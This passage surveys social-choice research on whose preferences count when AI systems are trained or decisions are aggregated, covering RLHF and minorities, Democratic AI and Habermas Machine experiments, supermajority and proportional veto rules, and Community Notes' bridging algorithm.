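Some developers may prefer to estimate each person's preferences separately and then combine them. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, a project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They represented each person's views as a vector, a list of weights on features such as the victims' ages, and suggested averaging the vectors. The car would then choose whichever outcome scored higher under the averaged weights.

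Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what this does to a minority. In their model there are two groups, and everyone within a group has the same preferences. They counted how often the minority gets its way in the cases where the groups disagree. Even if everyone reports their views honestly, the minority wins less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge. Their formula gives these results:

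| Cases on which the groups agree | Disputes won by a 40% minority | Disputes won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 33% | 34% | 12% |
| 17% | 26% | 6% |

Dishonest reporting makes the outcome worse for the minority, because the majority can always exaggerate its views just enough to make the average match its true preferences. Suppose the groups agree on half of all cases and the minority is 40% of the population. With honest reports, the average lies 34 degrees from the majority's vector. If the majority reports a vector tilted 42 degrees further away from the minority, the average matches its true preferences exactly. The minority gains nothing by changing its own report, so this is an equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any equilibrium of this kind. When the groups are similar in size and hold nearly opposite views, no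 such equilibrium exists and each side keeps wanting to change its report.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean reduces the incentive to exaggerate, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and following their preferences gives the minority its proportional share, and nobody gains by lying. Feffer and colleagues repeat an objection from earlier economists that this leaves too much to chance for momentous decisions.

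These results do not carry over directly to RLHF, because it pools choices rather than averaging vectors. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that RLHF has the same average effect as the random draw in the idealised case where raters always choose according to their preferences and each rater has the same weight on every question. Raters then have no reason to misreport. This again applies before stronger optimisation makes the draw more like a vote.

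### How strongly people care

A comparison records which output a person prefers but not how strongly. If everyone always chooses their favourite, the data are the same whether 60 people barely prefer A and 40 find it unbearable, or 60 are enthusiastic about A and 40 hardly mind it.

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose less consistently when they care less, so the developer gets a little information about how strongly raters care. But this information fades quickly as preferences get stronger. Suppose 60 raters would each gain 3 units from A and 40 would each gain 5 units from B. Under the formula, A wins about 57% of the comparisons, although B would bring a total gain of 200 units against 180 for A. If the 40 would each gain 10 units instead of 5, B's total would rise to 400, but A would still win about 57%.

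Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem is general, because two populations can produce identical comparisons even when a different output would be best for each. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. With one comparison per person, a developer also cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two outputs from one that is bitterly and evenly divided, where consent is at risk.

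Developers could collect better data by asking each person to make two comparisons. Under some assumptions about the structure of people's preferences, this is enough to work out which types of people the population contains. Developers could also record how long someone takes to choose, which can indicate how strongly they feel. Asking people directly how much they care would give them a reason to exaggerate.

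The random draw does not solve this problem either. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the total welfare it produces can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The worst cases occur when a small group cares intensely about something and nearly everyone else weakly prefers the opposite. They did not find this pattern in four real datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving cars and chatbot responses. But they calculated that RLHF would leave some of 2,387 people who had rated chatbot responses worse off than if the model had picked between responses at random.

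### Personalised models and shared decisions

Developers could extend the earlier idea of separate AI systems for different groups by giving each person their own. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled ratings serves an average user who does not exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a personalised system can give each group what it wants, so the minority gains without the majority losing anything. Gârbacea cites a benchmark on which personalised models did 15–30% better than ordinary ones.

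Developers can adapt a model to each user by adding a small set of adjustable weights or by describing the user's preferences in the prompt, so they do not have to train a complete model for every person. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's preferences from a few choices by comparing them with other users' choices.

Personalisation also has risks. A system that knows a person's values and weaknesses can more easily manipulate that person, and one that always agrees with its user may cut them off from other views. Gârbacea thinks developers can manage these risks by limiting what a model may adapt. It could freely change its tone, level of detail and format, but should not change its factual accuracy or its refusal to help people harm others.

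That limit excludes most of the decisions for which losers' consent matters. Gârbacea's test is whether a behaviour affects anyone besides the user, and decisions that bind a group always do. Two doctors' personalised assistants may recommend different patients for the same kidney, but only one patient can have it. The hospital still needs a single rule, and some people will disagree with whichever one it adopts.

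What to personalise is also a shared decision. Gârbacea suggests settling it through open deliberation and processes that people can contest. If one person thinks the model should discuss a subject that everyone else wants it to refuse, that person will lose the argument, and no personal setting will give them what they want.

An authority that makes the same kind of decision many times could divide the decisions between groups. If 60% of citizens want a hospital to give kidneys to the youngest patients first and 40% want it to go by time on the waiting list, the hospital could choose between the two rules at random for each kidney, with 60% and 40% odds. Both groups would get their share over time, but a patient who missed a kidney because of the draw might find the draw harder to accept than either rule. A single decision, such as where to build a dam, cannot be divided this way. Wojtowicz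 and colleagues' method would let the authority limit how badly anyone may fare under the chosen policy, but somebody would still have to set the limit.

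## Experiments that trained AI to win votes or endorsement

The mathematical results describe raters whose preferences stay fixed and who do nothing when they lose, but real people may change their minds or stop cooperating. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have trained AI systems to win votes or endorsement and then tested them on small groups. In the clearest case, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI to share out money in whatever way would win the most votes (*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*).

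### One rich player and three poorer ones

Four strangers play an online game for real money. In each round, the "head" player receives 10 coins and the three "tail" players each receive 2, 4, 6 or 8, depending on the version of the game. In a fifth version, everyone receives 10. All four players privately decide how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60% and is then divided among the players by a rule called the referee.

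Koster and colleagues compared the AI's rule with three others that represent familiar views of justice. Suppose the head puts in 5 of their 10 coins, while the tails have 4 coins each and put in all of them. The 17 coins grow to 27.2, which the three rules divide as follows:

| Rule | Head gets back | Each tail gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Pay by contribution (1.6 coins for every coin put in) | 8.0 | 6.4 |
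| Pay relative to endowment (shares depend on the fraction of their coins that players put in) | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, players get back only 0.4 of a coin for each coin they put in the fund, so they gain by keeping their money and taking a share of what others contribute. Contributions fell over the ten rounds. Dividing the fund by contribution gives everyone a reason to invest but preserves the initial inequality. Dividing it by contribution relative to endowment helps the tails, but the head in the example puts in 5 coins, gets back 3.9, and would do better to keep all 10.

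### Training on simulated voters

Training required far more games than people could play, so the researchers built simulated players, neural networks that had learned from earlier games to predict how much a person would contribute next. People had mostly voted for the referee who paid them more in proportion to their endowment, so the researchers made the simulated players vote the same way.

Training took 10,000 steps. At each step, the AI divided the fund in 512 simulated games, and another 512 games used pay relative to endowment, the human rule that had done best in a simulated tournament. Comparing the two sets of games gave 2,048 votes, and training adjusted the AI's rule to win more of them. The resulting rule resembled pay relative to endowment but was harsher on free riders, returning almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

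New groups of people then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, without knowing which was which, and voted for the one to use in a final set of rounds. The first column of figures below covers all five versions of the game. The other two are totals of the counts in Koster and colleagues' charts for the four versions with unequal endowments.

| Rival to the AI's rule | All votes for the AI's rule | Tail players | Head players |
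|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Pay by contribution | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
| Pay relative to endowment | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |

The AI's rule won all three contests overall, but when endowments were most unequal, it did no better than the rule that paid players relative to their endowments. The AI also beat 61 people whom the researchers had trained as referees and paid £2 for each vote they won, with 62.4% of players preferring the AI.

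The vote between the AI's rule and pay by contribution comes closest to a majority overruling a minority. More than three quarters of the tails wanted the AI's rule, and more than three quarters of the heads did not. Self-interest explains much of this split. When Koster and colleagues asked players about the two referees after the vote, the best predictor of a player's choice was which referee they thought would make them better off. Their views on fairness predicted it less strongly.

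### Losers who can withhold something

The researchers trained a second AI in the same way, but its simulated players adjusted their contributions to earn more for themselves instead of imitating people. The resulting scheme paid out mainly to the tails and gave little to the head. With real people, the head soon stopped contributing, and the smaller fund left everyone worse off, including the tails. The scheme lost to the first AI's rule, which won 57.2% of 736 votes, even though the tails cast three out of every four votes.

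The tails do not seem to have rejected the scheme in every version of the game. In the two most unequal versions, 113 of the 219 tail players voted for it even though it had driven the head away. It lost in those versions because 50 of the 73 heads voted against it. In the two versions with milder inequality, 63% of the tails also voted against it.

The head's bargaining power came from having coins that the others needed. Suppose again that the tails have 4 coins each. If everyone contributes all their coins, the fund grows to 35.2. A referee could return 10 to the head, who then loses nothing, and give each tail 8.4. If the tails take the whole fund and the head withdraws, they have only their own 12 coins to invest and end up with 6.4 each, less than they would get by keeping the head in.

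Koster and colleagues did not test a game with a poor minority, but the same arithmetic shows what would happen. Suppose three players have 10 coins each and the fourth has 2. If everyone contributes everything and the referee divides the fund equally, each player gets 12.8. If the three rich players take the whole fund and the poor one withdraws, the rich get 16 each. The poor player's 2 coins add only 3.2 to the fund, so the others would never pay more than that to keep the player in, and a player with no coins would have nothing to bargain with.

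Losers can therefore discipline a majority when it needs something they hold and they can withhold it without too much harm to themselves. It also matters how soon the majority sees the effect. The tails played ten rounds under each scheme before they voted, so they could see the fund shrink, whereas a government that closes a school may not learn for years which families moved away. The designer also has to anticipate how the losers will react. The second AI's simulated players presumably went on contributing when real heads would have stopped, so training never penalised the AI for neglecting the heads.

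Outside the laboratory, a head player resembles a wealthy taxpayer who can move abroad or a large customer who can cancel a contract. A family waiting for public housing has nothing comparable to withhold, and neither does a small religious group among a chatbot's millions of users. The threat of withdrawal protects only those strong enough to make it, as does the equilibrium that keeps defeated parties loyal to democracy.

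### A vote that set the odds

In the elections run by Koster and colleagues, each referee's chance of being used in the final rounds equaled its share of the group's four votes. A head player who voted alone against three tail players still had a 25% chance of getting the referee they wanted. Nobody could gain by voting insincerely. Koster and colleagues call these elections majoritarian, but the procedure was closer to following the choice of one randomly drawn voter than to majority rule, so it did not amplify the majority's influence.

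Training also rewarded the AI for every extra vote, so winning a fourth vote in a group counted as much as winning the third. An AI that only had to secure a majority would have gained nothing from the fourth. The results may therefore understate how badly such an AI would treat the one player whose vote it didn't need.

The final rounds could have tested losers' consent directly, since some players had to invest under a referee they had just voted against. Their contributions would show whether they kept cooperating. Koster and colleagues left these rounds out of their analysis, so the experiment shows which rule people preferred but not how the losers behaved afterwards.

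### The warning about majorities and the dispute over the name

Koster and colleagues warn that Democratic AI may inherit democracy's tendency towards majority tyranny. They think the problem is less acute in their game because the minority was rich. They explain on DeepMind's website that they set the game up this way to match most societies. In other uses, the method could favour a majority over a vulnerable group. One remedy they mention is to change what the AI maximises, much as the law often protects minorities from elected governments. In an earlier version of the paper, they raise the option of combining the vote-winning objective with hard or soft constraints that encourage fairness or protect particular groups. They neither recommend nor reject this, and say there are no straightforward solutions.

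Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to calling the method democratic. They see it as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. They draw on several theories of democracy to say what is missing. Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for the right to govern. Robert Dahl stressed the organised groups that press their members' interests. Deliberative democrats think people should exchange arguments and may change their preferences as a result. Chantal Mouffe thinks some conflicts cannot and should not be reconciled. Sætra and colleagues fear that using the word "democratic" loosely will make it easier for experts and technology companies to take over political decisions.

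Koster and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism in their 2022 paper. They reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies that elected representatives could then adopt or refuse. In the earlier version, they add that people choose the rival policies and study the AI's rule before anyone uses it. These points address the worry about experts taking over better than the complaint about the name. Players in the game could only invest and vote. Unlike the losers of a real election, they could not join a party, replace a leader or persuade the others.

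*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) later changed the method so that it did not need a strong human rule to train against. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studied a resource that runs out if people take from it without giving back. Players ended up with more under the AI than under simpler rules. The AI was generous when the resource was plentiful and gave less to people who failed to contribute, but only temporarily, so they could recover. The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that they could explain, which worked about as well as the AI's and was more popular with players.

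### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers later worked on a system that does take in people's arguments. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The machine writes statements that a divided group might endorse, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

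About five people, who never talk to each other directly, each write a paragraph giving their opinion. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a personalised reward model predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predictions as ballots in a simulated election to choose which statements to show. The participants then rank those statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses these to produce revised statements, which the group also ranks.

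The election uses the Schulze method, a form of ranked voting that selects the Condorcet winner if there is one. It also has a property called independence of clones, which prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting the vote. But it gives a minority no special protection, and in the earlier three-output example it would choose A, the majority's favourite.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that a predecessor of the system tried several rules, including one that considered only the participant who disagreed most. They write that rules of this kind have a drawback, because comparing how strongly people feel rewards exaggeration. But they add that a developer could still adjust the voting rule to give minorities more weight.

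In the main test, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a trained human mediator who could earn a large bonus. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In later tests, they chose the machine's revised statement over its first attempt 64% to 68% of the time. Revisions did better when they drew on people's criticisms than when the machine was not given them.

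Groups were less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people only read each other's opinions. Support for the majority's position rose, so the groups converged partly because people in the minority changed their minds. If the arguments persuaded them, they no longer count as losers. If they gave way because a polished statement made their own view look hopeless, their agreement may not last once they have to live with a policy.

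### What became of minority opinions

To measure each side's influence, Tessler and colleagues converted the opinions and the winning statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated which mixture of opinions best reproduced each winning statement. Before any criticism, each side had influence in proportion to its size, but after the criticisms, the minority had more than its share. In a separate comparison, outside raters thought the machine captured the majority's view better than human mediators did, but found no clear difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

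*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) points out that the minority's influence holds only on average across these experiments. The system does not guarantee that influence, so a particular minority could still be left out. A minority could also influence a statement's wording without influencing the decision, since a statement may describe the minority's objections at length and then recommend what the majority wants. The groups made no binding decisions, so the experiments cannot show whether such a statement would make defeat easier to accept.

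In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues identify other ways a minority could lose influence. The reward model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, which would distort their simulated ballots. The drafts may not cover the full range of opinion, because the system only avoids exact duplicates. For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in stages. Residents could inspect the statement at every stage. But a view held by one resident in ten would have about one supporter at each table, and a majority rule could remove it before the tables' statements were combined.

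Critics question whether AI should aim to maximise agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not want deliberation organised around consensus, so a machine that maximises agreement may work against the kind of discussion he had in mind. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in political life. Tessler and colleagues accept that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, and say it is an open question whether a policy needs these to win lasting acceptance.

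*Habermolt* (2026) reduces personal contact further by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This saves people the work of reading and replying, so many more could be included. But if losers accept a decision partly because they took part in making it, they may be less willing to accept it when a representative took part for them.

### Keeping disagreement in the training data

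Unlike the Habermas Machine, most model training combines people's opinions without trying to reconcile them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost when developers replace several people's ratings with a majority label. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

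The researchers processed the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven language models. They used direct preference optimization, a method that trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The changes in toxicity, relative to models without this training, were:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
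| Average them | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority labels did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. The finding counts against Xiao and colleagues' advice to use majority labels, because doing so may discard information that would have made a model safer.

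Averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves one number per response and no record of who disagreed. The benefit may therefore come less from preserving separate voices than from recording how toxic people found a response overall. For example, if two raters give a response 2 out of 5 for toxicity and the third gives it 5, the majority label is 2 but the average is 3. When Ali and colleagues reduced the five-point scale to a choice between toxic and not toxic, the improvement fell from 0.242 to 0.198, which fits this explanation. Using only unanimous ratings may have worked poorly because dropping every disputed response removes most of the data.

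The raters also did not divide into clear blocs. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings became slightly less toxic than models trained on men's. But agreement within each group was also low. Many raters who are outvoted on one response may therefore be in the majority on the next, rather than belonging to a persistent minority.

Ali and colleagues measured toxicity with another AI model, GPT-4o mini, whose scores matched expert judgments 85% of the time. They did not ask the outvoted raters whether they preferred the models trained on their ratings. Someone who found the original responses harmless might see the less toxic model as overcautious. Ali and colleagues call for data from more countries and a wider range of people, since conservatives, older people and gender minorities were underrepresented among their raters.

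## Supermajorities, vetoes and agreement across groups

An AI trained to win votes has to please only as many people as the voting rule requires, so designers who want to protect the rest can set a stricter rule. A supermajority rule requires more than a simple majority to make a change, such as two thirds of the votes. A veto lets a particular group block a change. Under either rule, a change needs the consent of some people who would otherwise have lost. Both rules also need a default outcome for when people fail to agree, and they work best for the people who like that default.

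### The case for a simple majority

In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, May (1952) proved that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four conditions. The rule must always give a result, which may be a tie. It must be anonymous, so it makes no difference who cast which vote. It must be neutral between the options, so that if every voter switched sides, the result would switch too. It must also respond to votes, so that if an option is winning or tied and one more voter moves towards it, that option wins.

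To prove this, suppose equal numbers vote for X and Y. If everyone switched sides, the totals would stay the same, so anonymity requires the same result, while neutrality requires the opposite one. Only a tie satisfies both. One more vote for X must then make X the winner, and further votes for X cannot undo that. A veto for one named group breaks anonymity, and a two-thirds rule breaks neutrality because keeping the current law takes fewer votes than changing it.

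Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, defended majority rule from the point of view of a committee member who does not know what proposals will come up. Rae assumed that each member is equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, decides independently of the others, and cares equally about every issue. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, then proved Rae's result that majority rule makes such a member least likely to be on the losing side.

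With three voters, the calculation is easy. Under majority rule, a voter loses only if both of the others disagree, which happens a quarter of the time, so each voter gets their way 75% of the time. Now suppose that a change needs all three votes and the status quo stands otherwise. A voter who opposes the change always gets their way. A voter who favours it succeeds only if both of the others agree, a quarter of the time. The average is

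$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 62.5\%$$

The advantage of majority rule shrinks in large groups, where one vote rarely matters:

| Voters | Gets their way under majority rule | Gets their way under unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 69% | 53% |
| 101 | 54% | 50% |

Rae observes that a conservative may mind getting an unwanted change more than missing a wanted one. In the three-voter case, majority rule imposes an unwanted change on a given voter one time in eight and denies them a wanted change equally often. Unanimity never imposes an unwanted change, but it denies a wanted one three times in eight. Unanimity is therefore better for anyone who thinks getting an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as missing a wanted one.

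The result also depends on voters deciding independently. Suppose that two of the three voters always agree and the third always takes the other side. Under majority rule, the pair always outvote the third. Under unanimity, nothing ever changes, so if the pair favour change half the time, all three voters get their way half the time. The third voter gains a lot, but only because the status quo sometimes happens to suit them. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that majority rule is best in many situations, but that in some where preferences are correlated, another rule would be better for everyone, judged before they know what they will want.

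### The cost of getting people to agree

Rae treats every loss as equally serious, but few people would accept even odds on a vote that could take away their home. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock allow for some losses being worse than others in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a person choosing a rule for a class of future decisions and adding up two kinds of cost.

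External costs are the harm a person expects from decisions other people make against their interests. These costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and they reach zero at unanimity because nobody would agree to their own harm. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people required, steeply so near unanimity. If a proposal needs 60 votes out of 100, its supporters can replace anyone who asks too much for their vote. If it needs all 100, every voter can hold out for most of the benefit. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost, which need not be a bare majority.

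Buchanan and Tullock think the size of the majority required should vary with the stakes. They would require something close to unanimity for decisions that take away established property rights, and less for ordinary public business such as fire safety or mosquito control. The same reasoning would support a stricter rule for an AI system that can take away someone's housing than for a chatbot's tone.

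Rae doubts that anyone can add the two costs on a single scale. More seriously, unanimity protects everyone only if leaving things alone harms nobody. Tenants in dangerous flats suffer when a landlord blocks a safety law, but Buchanan and Tullock don't count this harm among the external costs of collective decisions.

### Vetoes for particular groups

A constitution can require agreement from each of several groups instead of a larger share of the total vote. John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century American vice-president, distinguishes two kinds of majority in *Union and Liberty*, a collection of his writings. A numerical majority is a majority of all citizens counted together, while a concurrent majority requires a majority within each major interest, which gives each interest a veto over the others. Calhoun thought a numerical majority would exploit the minority as readily as any king, and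 that written limits would not stop it because the majority would interpret them. With vetoes, the groups have to compromise, because otherwise the government cannot function.

Calhoun's career illustrates the danger of group vetoes. He most wanted to protect the slaveholding South, and his scheme gave no veto to the people whom Southerners enslaved. Whoever speaks for a group controls its veto, and can use it to protect the group's power over people inside it as well as its freedom from people outside.

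Lijphart (1998), in *Consensus and Consensus Democracy*, describes a narrower version, in which minorities have a formal or informal veto over only "the most vital and fundamental matters". The veto comes with three other arrangements: a government that includes all the important groups, as much self-rule as possible for each, and proportional shares of seats and public jobs. Lijphart lists eleven countries whose leaders agreed to share power, from Canada in 1840 to South Africa in 1994. Most did so amid great tension or violence, and almost none copied an earlier agreement. Lijphart concludes that power-sharing was the rational choice for rivals who might otherwise fight. As in Przeworski's account of elections, a group that poses no threat can expect little from such a bargain.

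In *Power sharing*, Wolff and Cordell list Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and, so far, Belgium as cases where power sharing brought long periods of stable democracy, and Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia as cases where it did not. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the veto, because these countries differed in wealth, neighbours and history, and each adopted the veto alongside other arrangements.

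### Whom a supermajority rule protects

The political scientist Anthony McGann argued in 2004 that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any supermajority rule. A higher threshold makes bad laws harder to pass but also harder to repeal, so it protects whoever prefers the status quo, whether they are a vulnerable minority, landlords or slaveholders. In the United States, southern senators obstructed civil rights laws for decades with the filibuster, which lets a minority of the Senate delay a bill indefinitely.

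A higher threshold can even weaken the smallest group. One of McGann's examples has eight voters in blocs of three, three and two. Under majority rule a proposal needs five votes, so any two blocs can pass it, and the bloc of two is as useful a partner as the others. If the threshold rises to six, only the two larger blocs can pass a proposal together, and the smallest can neither help pass one nor block it. It gains a veto only when the threshold reaches seven, and by then the other two blocs each have one as well.

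McGann proves a general version of this. Suppose a person does not know which group they will belong to or what the law will be, and they want to avoid being stuck with a terrible outcome. Raising the threshold never removes an outcome they could be stuck with and may add worse ones, because each increase leaves fewer coalitions able to overturn an outcome. Constitution-makers also cannot choose a safe status quo in advance, since new technology or court rulings can change what an old law does.

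This argument works best when majorities shift. An excluded party can then break up the governing coalition by offering one of its members a better deal, so treating any group too badly is risky. If the majority always votes together, a persistent minority has nobody to make that offer to. In Ingham and Kolodny's example of repeated votes on white supremacy, even a two-thirds rule would not help the black voters, because the white voters make up just over two thirds. A three-quarters rule would let the black voters block the policy if it were new. But if it were already law, its remaining supporters could use the same rule to keep it, even after almost half of the white voters had changed their minds.

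The smaller a minority is, the higher the threshold it needs to block a change. Under a two-thirds rule, a group needs more than a third of the votes to block one, and a group with 10% can do so only if the threshold is above 90%. *When Should the Majority Rule?* adds that supermajority rules for legislation protect the interests of whichever side is outvoted in the legislature, but arguably not anyone's rights. People who want to protect particular rights may do better to name those rights explicitly.

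### A veto in proportion to size

A small group can have some blocking power without a veto over everything. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out how in 1981, for decisions with more than two options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, explain the idea. If there are $m$ options, a group with share $s$ of the voters can block

$$\lceil ms \rceil - 1$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ten options, 40% of the voters can block three, and 10% can block none. The group does not have to register or even know that it exists. An option counts as blocked if enough voters all prefer the same long list of alternatives to it. For 40% of voters and ten options, the list must have at least seven entries. The options that nobody can block form the proportional veto core.

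There is always at least one option that no group has grounds to block. The proof is simplest when there is one more option than there are voters. The voters take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, until one survives. Suppose a group of four had grounds to block the survivor because all four preferred every option on some list to it. Four voters can block four options, so the list contains all but four options, and the survivor is one of those four. Each of the four voters struck out a different option that they liked less than the survivor, so none of these options was on the list. But only three options besides the survivor were off the list, so the group cannot have had grounds to block it.

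The rule changes the result in the earlier example, in which 60 of 100 raters rank the outputs A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. Each group can block one output, so the minority blocks A, the majority blocks C, and B remains. Ianovski and Kondratev use the same preferences to show that the right choice depends on what is being decided. If the options are prime ministers, A may be better, because a hostile majority could block most of what B proposed. If they are terms for ending an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the fighting. A maximal lottery picks A whatever the decision is about.

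This protection depends heavily on who writes the list. Without C, 40% of voters can block $\lceil 0.8 \rceil - 1 = 0$ of the two options, and with two options the proportional veto is the same as majority rule. A majority could also pad the list with near-copies of A. If the list contains four of them as well as B and C, the 40 raters can block only two of the six outputs, and a version of A wins.

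*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* tries to solve this problem for statements that a language model writes, where the options are practically endless. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues weight each option by how likely the model is to produce it. Suppose a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the rest of the time. Even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of what the model writes. Under the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, the insult can win if a slight majority prefers it, however many neutral versions there are.

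The procedure is simple enough to run on a large population. A model generates a batch of statements, and randomly chosen people each remove their least favourite until one is left. The number of statements and people needed depends on how precise the guarantee must be, not on the size of the population. In tests on preferences that ChatGPT generated for invented people, the procedure reliably found statements that few groups had grounds to block, while the Schulze method and plurality voting sometimes chose badly. A language model that wrote a compromise directly also did well, but only if it was properly adapted to the population. Nobody has yet shown that real minorities find these statements easier to accept.

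With this method, people are likely to dispute the choice of model instead, because a model that rarely writes what a minority wants weakens that minority's veto before anyone votes. Chooi and colleagues say that the mix of statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest generating it from the viewpoints of randomly chosen people, which would at least give small groups a share of the options.

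Other researchers have adapted the idea. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes a range of voting rules that trade off protecting minorities against how well the result suits voters overall. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the veto to choosing several options at once, which is closer to choosing a set of principles for an AI system.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

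The best-known system that requires agreement between opposing sides is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections or explanations for misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. Until March 2022, when X was still Twitter, a simple majority of ratings decided which notes appeared. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that the company then switched to a "bridging" algorithm, under which a note needs support from people with different points of view, and that polarization fell after the change. Meta has since adopted a bridging system, according to *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the programme works in different languages.

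*Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the basic model. It predicts the rating that person $i$ gives to note $j$ as

$$\mu + \alpha_i + \beta_j + p_i q_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $\alpha_i$ is how generous the rater usually is, and $\beta_j$ is the note's general helpfulness. In the last term, which covers partisanship, $p_i$ is the rater's position on a scale of opinion and $q_j$ is how far the note appeals to one end of it. The algorithm infers all of these from the ratings, so raters don't have to state a political affiliation. When people at one end like a note and people at the other end dislike it, the model attributes the pattern to $q_j$. X publishes the note only if $\beta_j$, the part that partisanship does not explain, is high enough.

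Suppose 80 raters are on one side and 20 are on the other, and that two notes get these ratings:

| | Helpful, says the side of 80 | Helpful, says the side of 20 | Share of all raters | Share after removing partisanship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Second note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A majority rule would rank the first note higher, while the bridging algorithm ranks the second higher. In this simplified case, a note's general helpfulness is the midpoint between the two sides' ratings, so the 20 raters have as much influence as a group as the 80.

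The algorithm protects a group only if the scale of opinion separates it from other raters. Suppose members of a small religion make up 5% of the raters on each side, and all of them reject a note that everyone else finds helpful. The note still gets 95% approval from each side, so it easily qualifies to be shown. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) examines a related weakness using 212.9 million ratings. People with the same politics may differ in how far they trust health agencies, mainstream news and official statistics, and a model with a single scale can miss this. The study also warns that a small language community may never have enough raters on both sides for any note to qualify.

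### Notes that never appear

*Community Notes* cites evidence that notes that pass are usually accurate, at least on some subjects, and Chooi and colleagues cite a study in which published notes reduced the spread of misleading posts. But the requirement for agreement keeps most notes hidden. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that users see around 10% of all notes and that this share is falling. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) dates the decline to May 2024 and suggests that note writers may give up when most of their notes are never shown.

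Many hidden notes are wrong or unnecessary, so that 10% does not measure the share of useful notes that appear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued the year before, estimated this more directly in 2024 by examining 283 misleading posts about the American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X had not shown the note to ordinary users on 209 of them, or 74%. The sample was small and the group judged accuracy itself, so the figure may not hold for other subjects, but it suggests that the algorithm hides many useful notes on divisive topics, where readers may need them most.

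Agreement can also break down after a note appears. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of notes that initially qualified for display later lost that status. Notes on posts by left-leaning authors were more likely to disappear than notes on posts by right-leaning ones. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) ran X's published algorithm on more than 218,000 notes and found that a very active minority of raters affects how stable a note's status is. A cross-group rule gives these raters an opportunity to do this, because one side can hide a note by withholding its approval.

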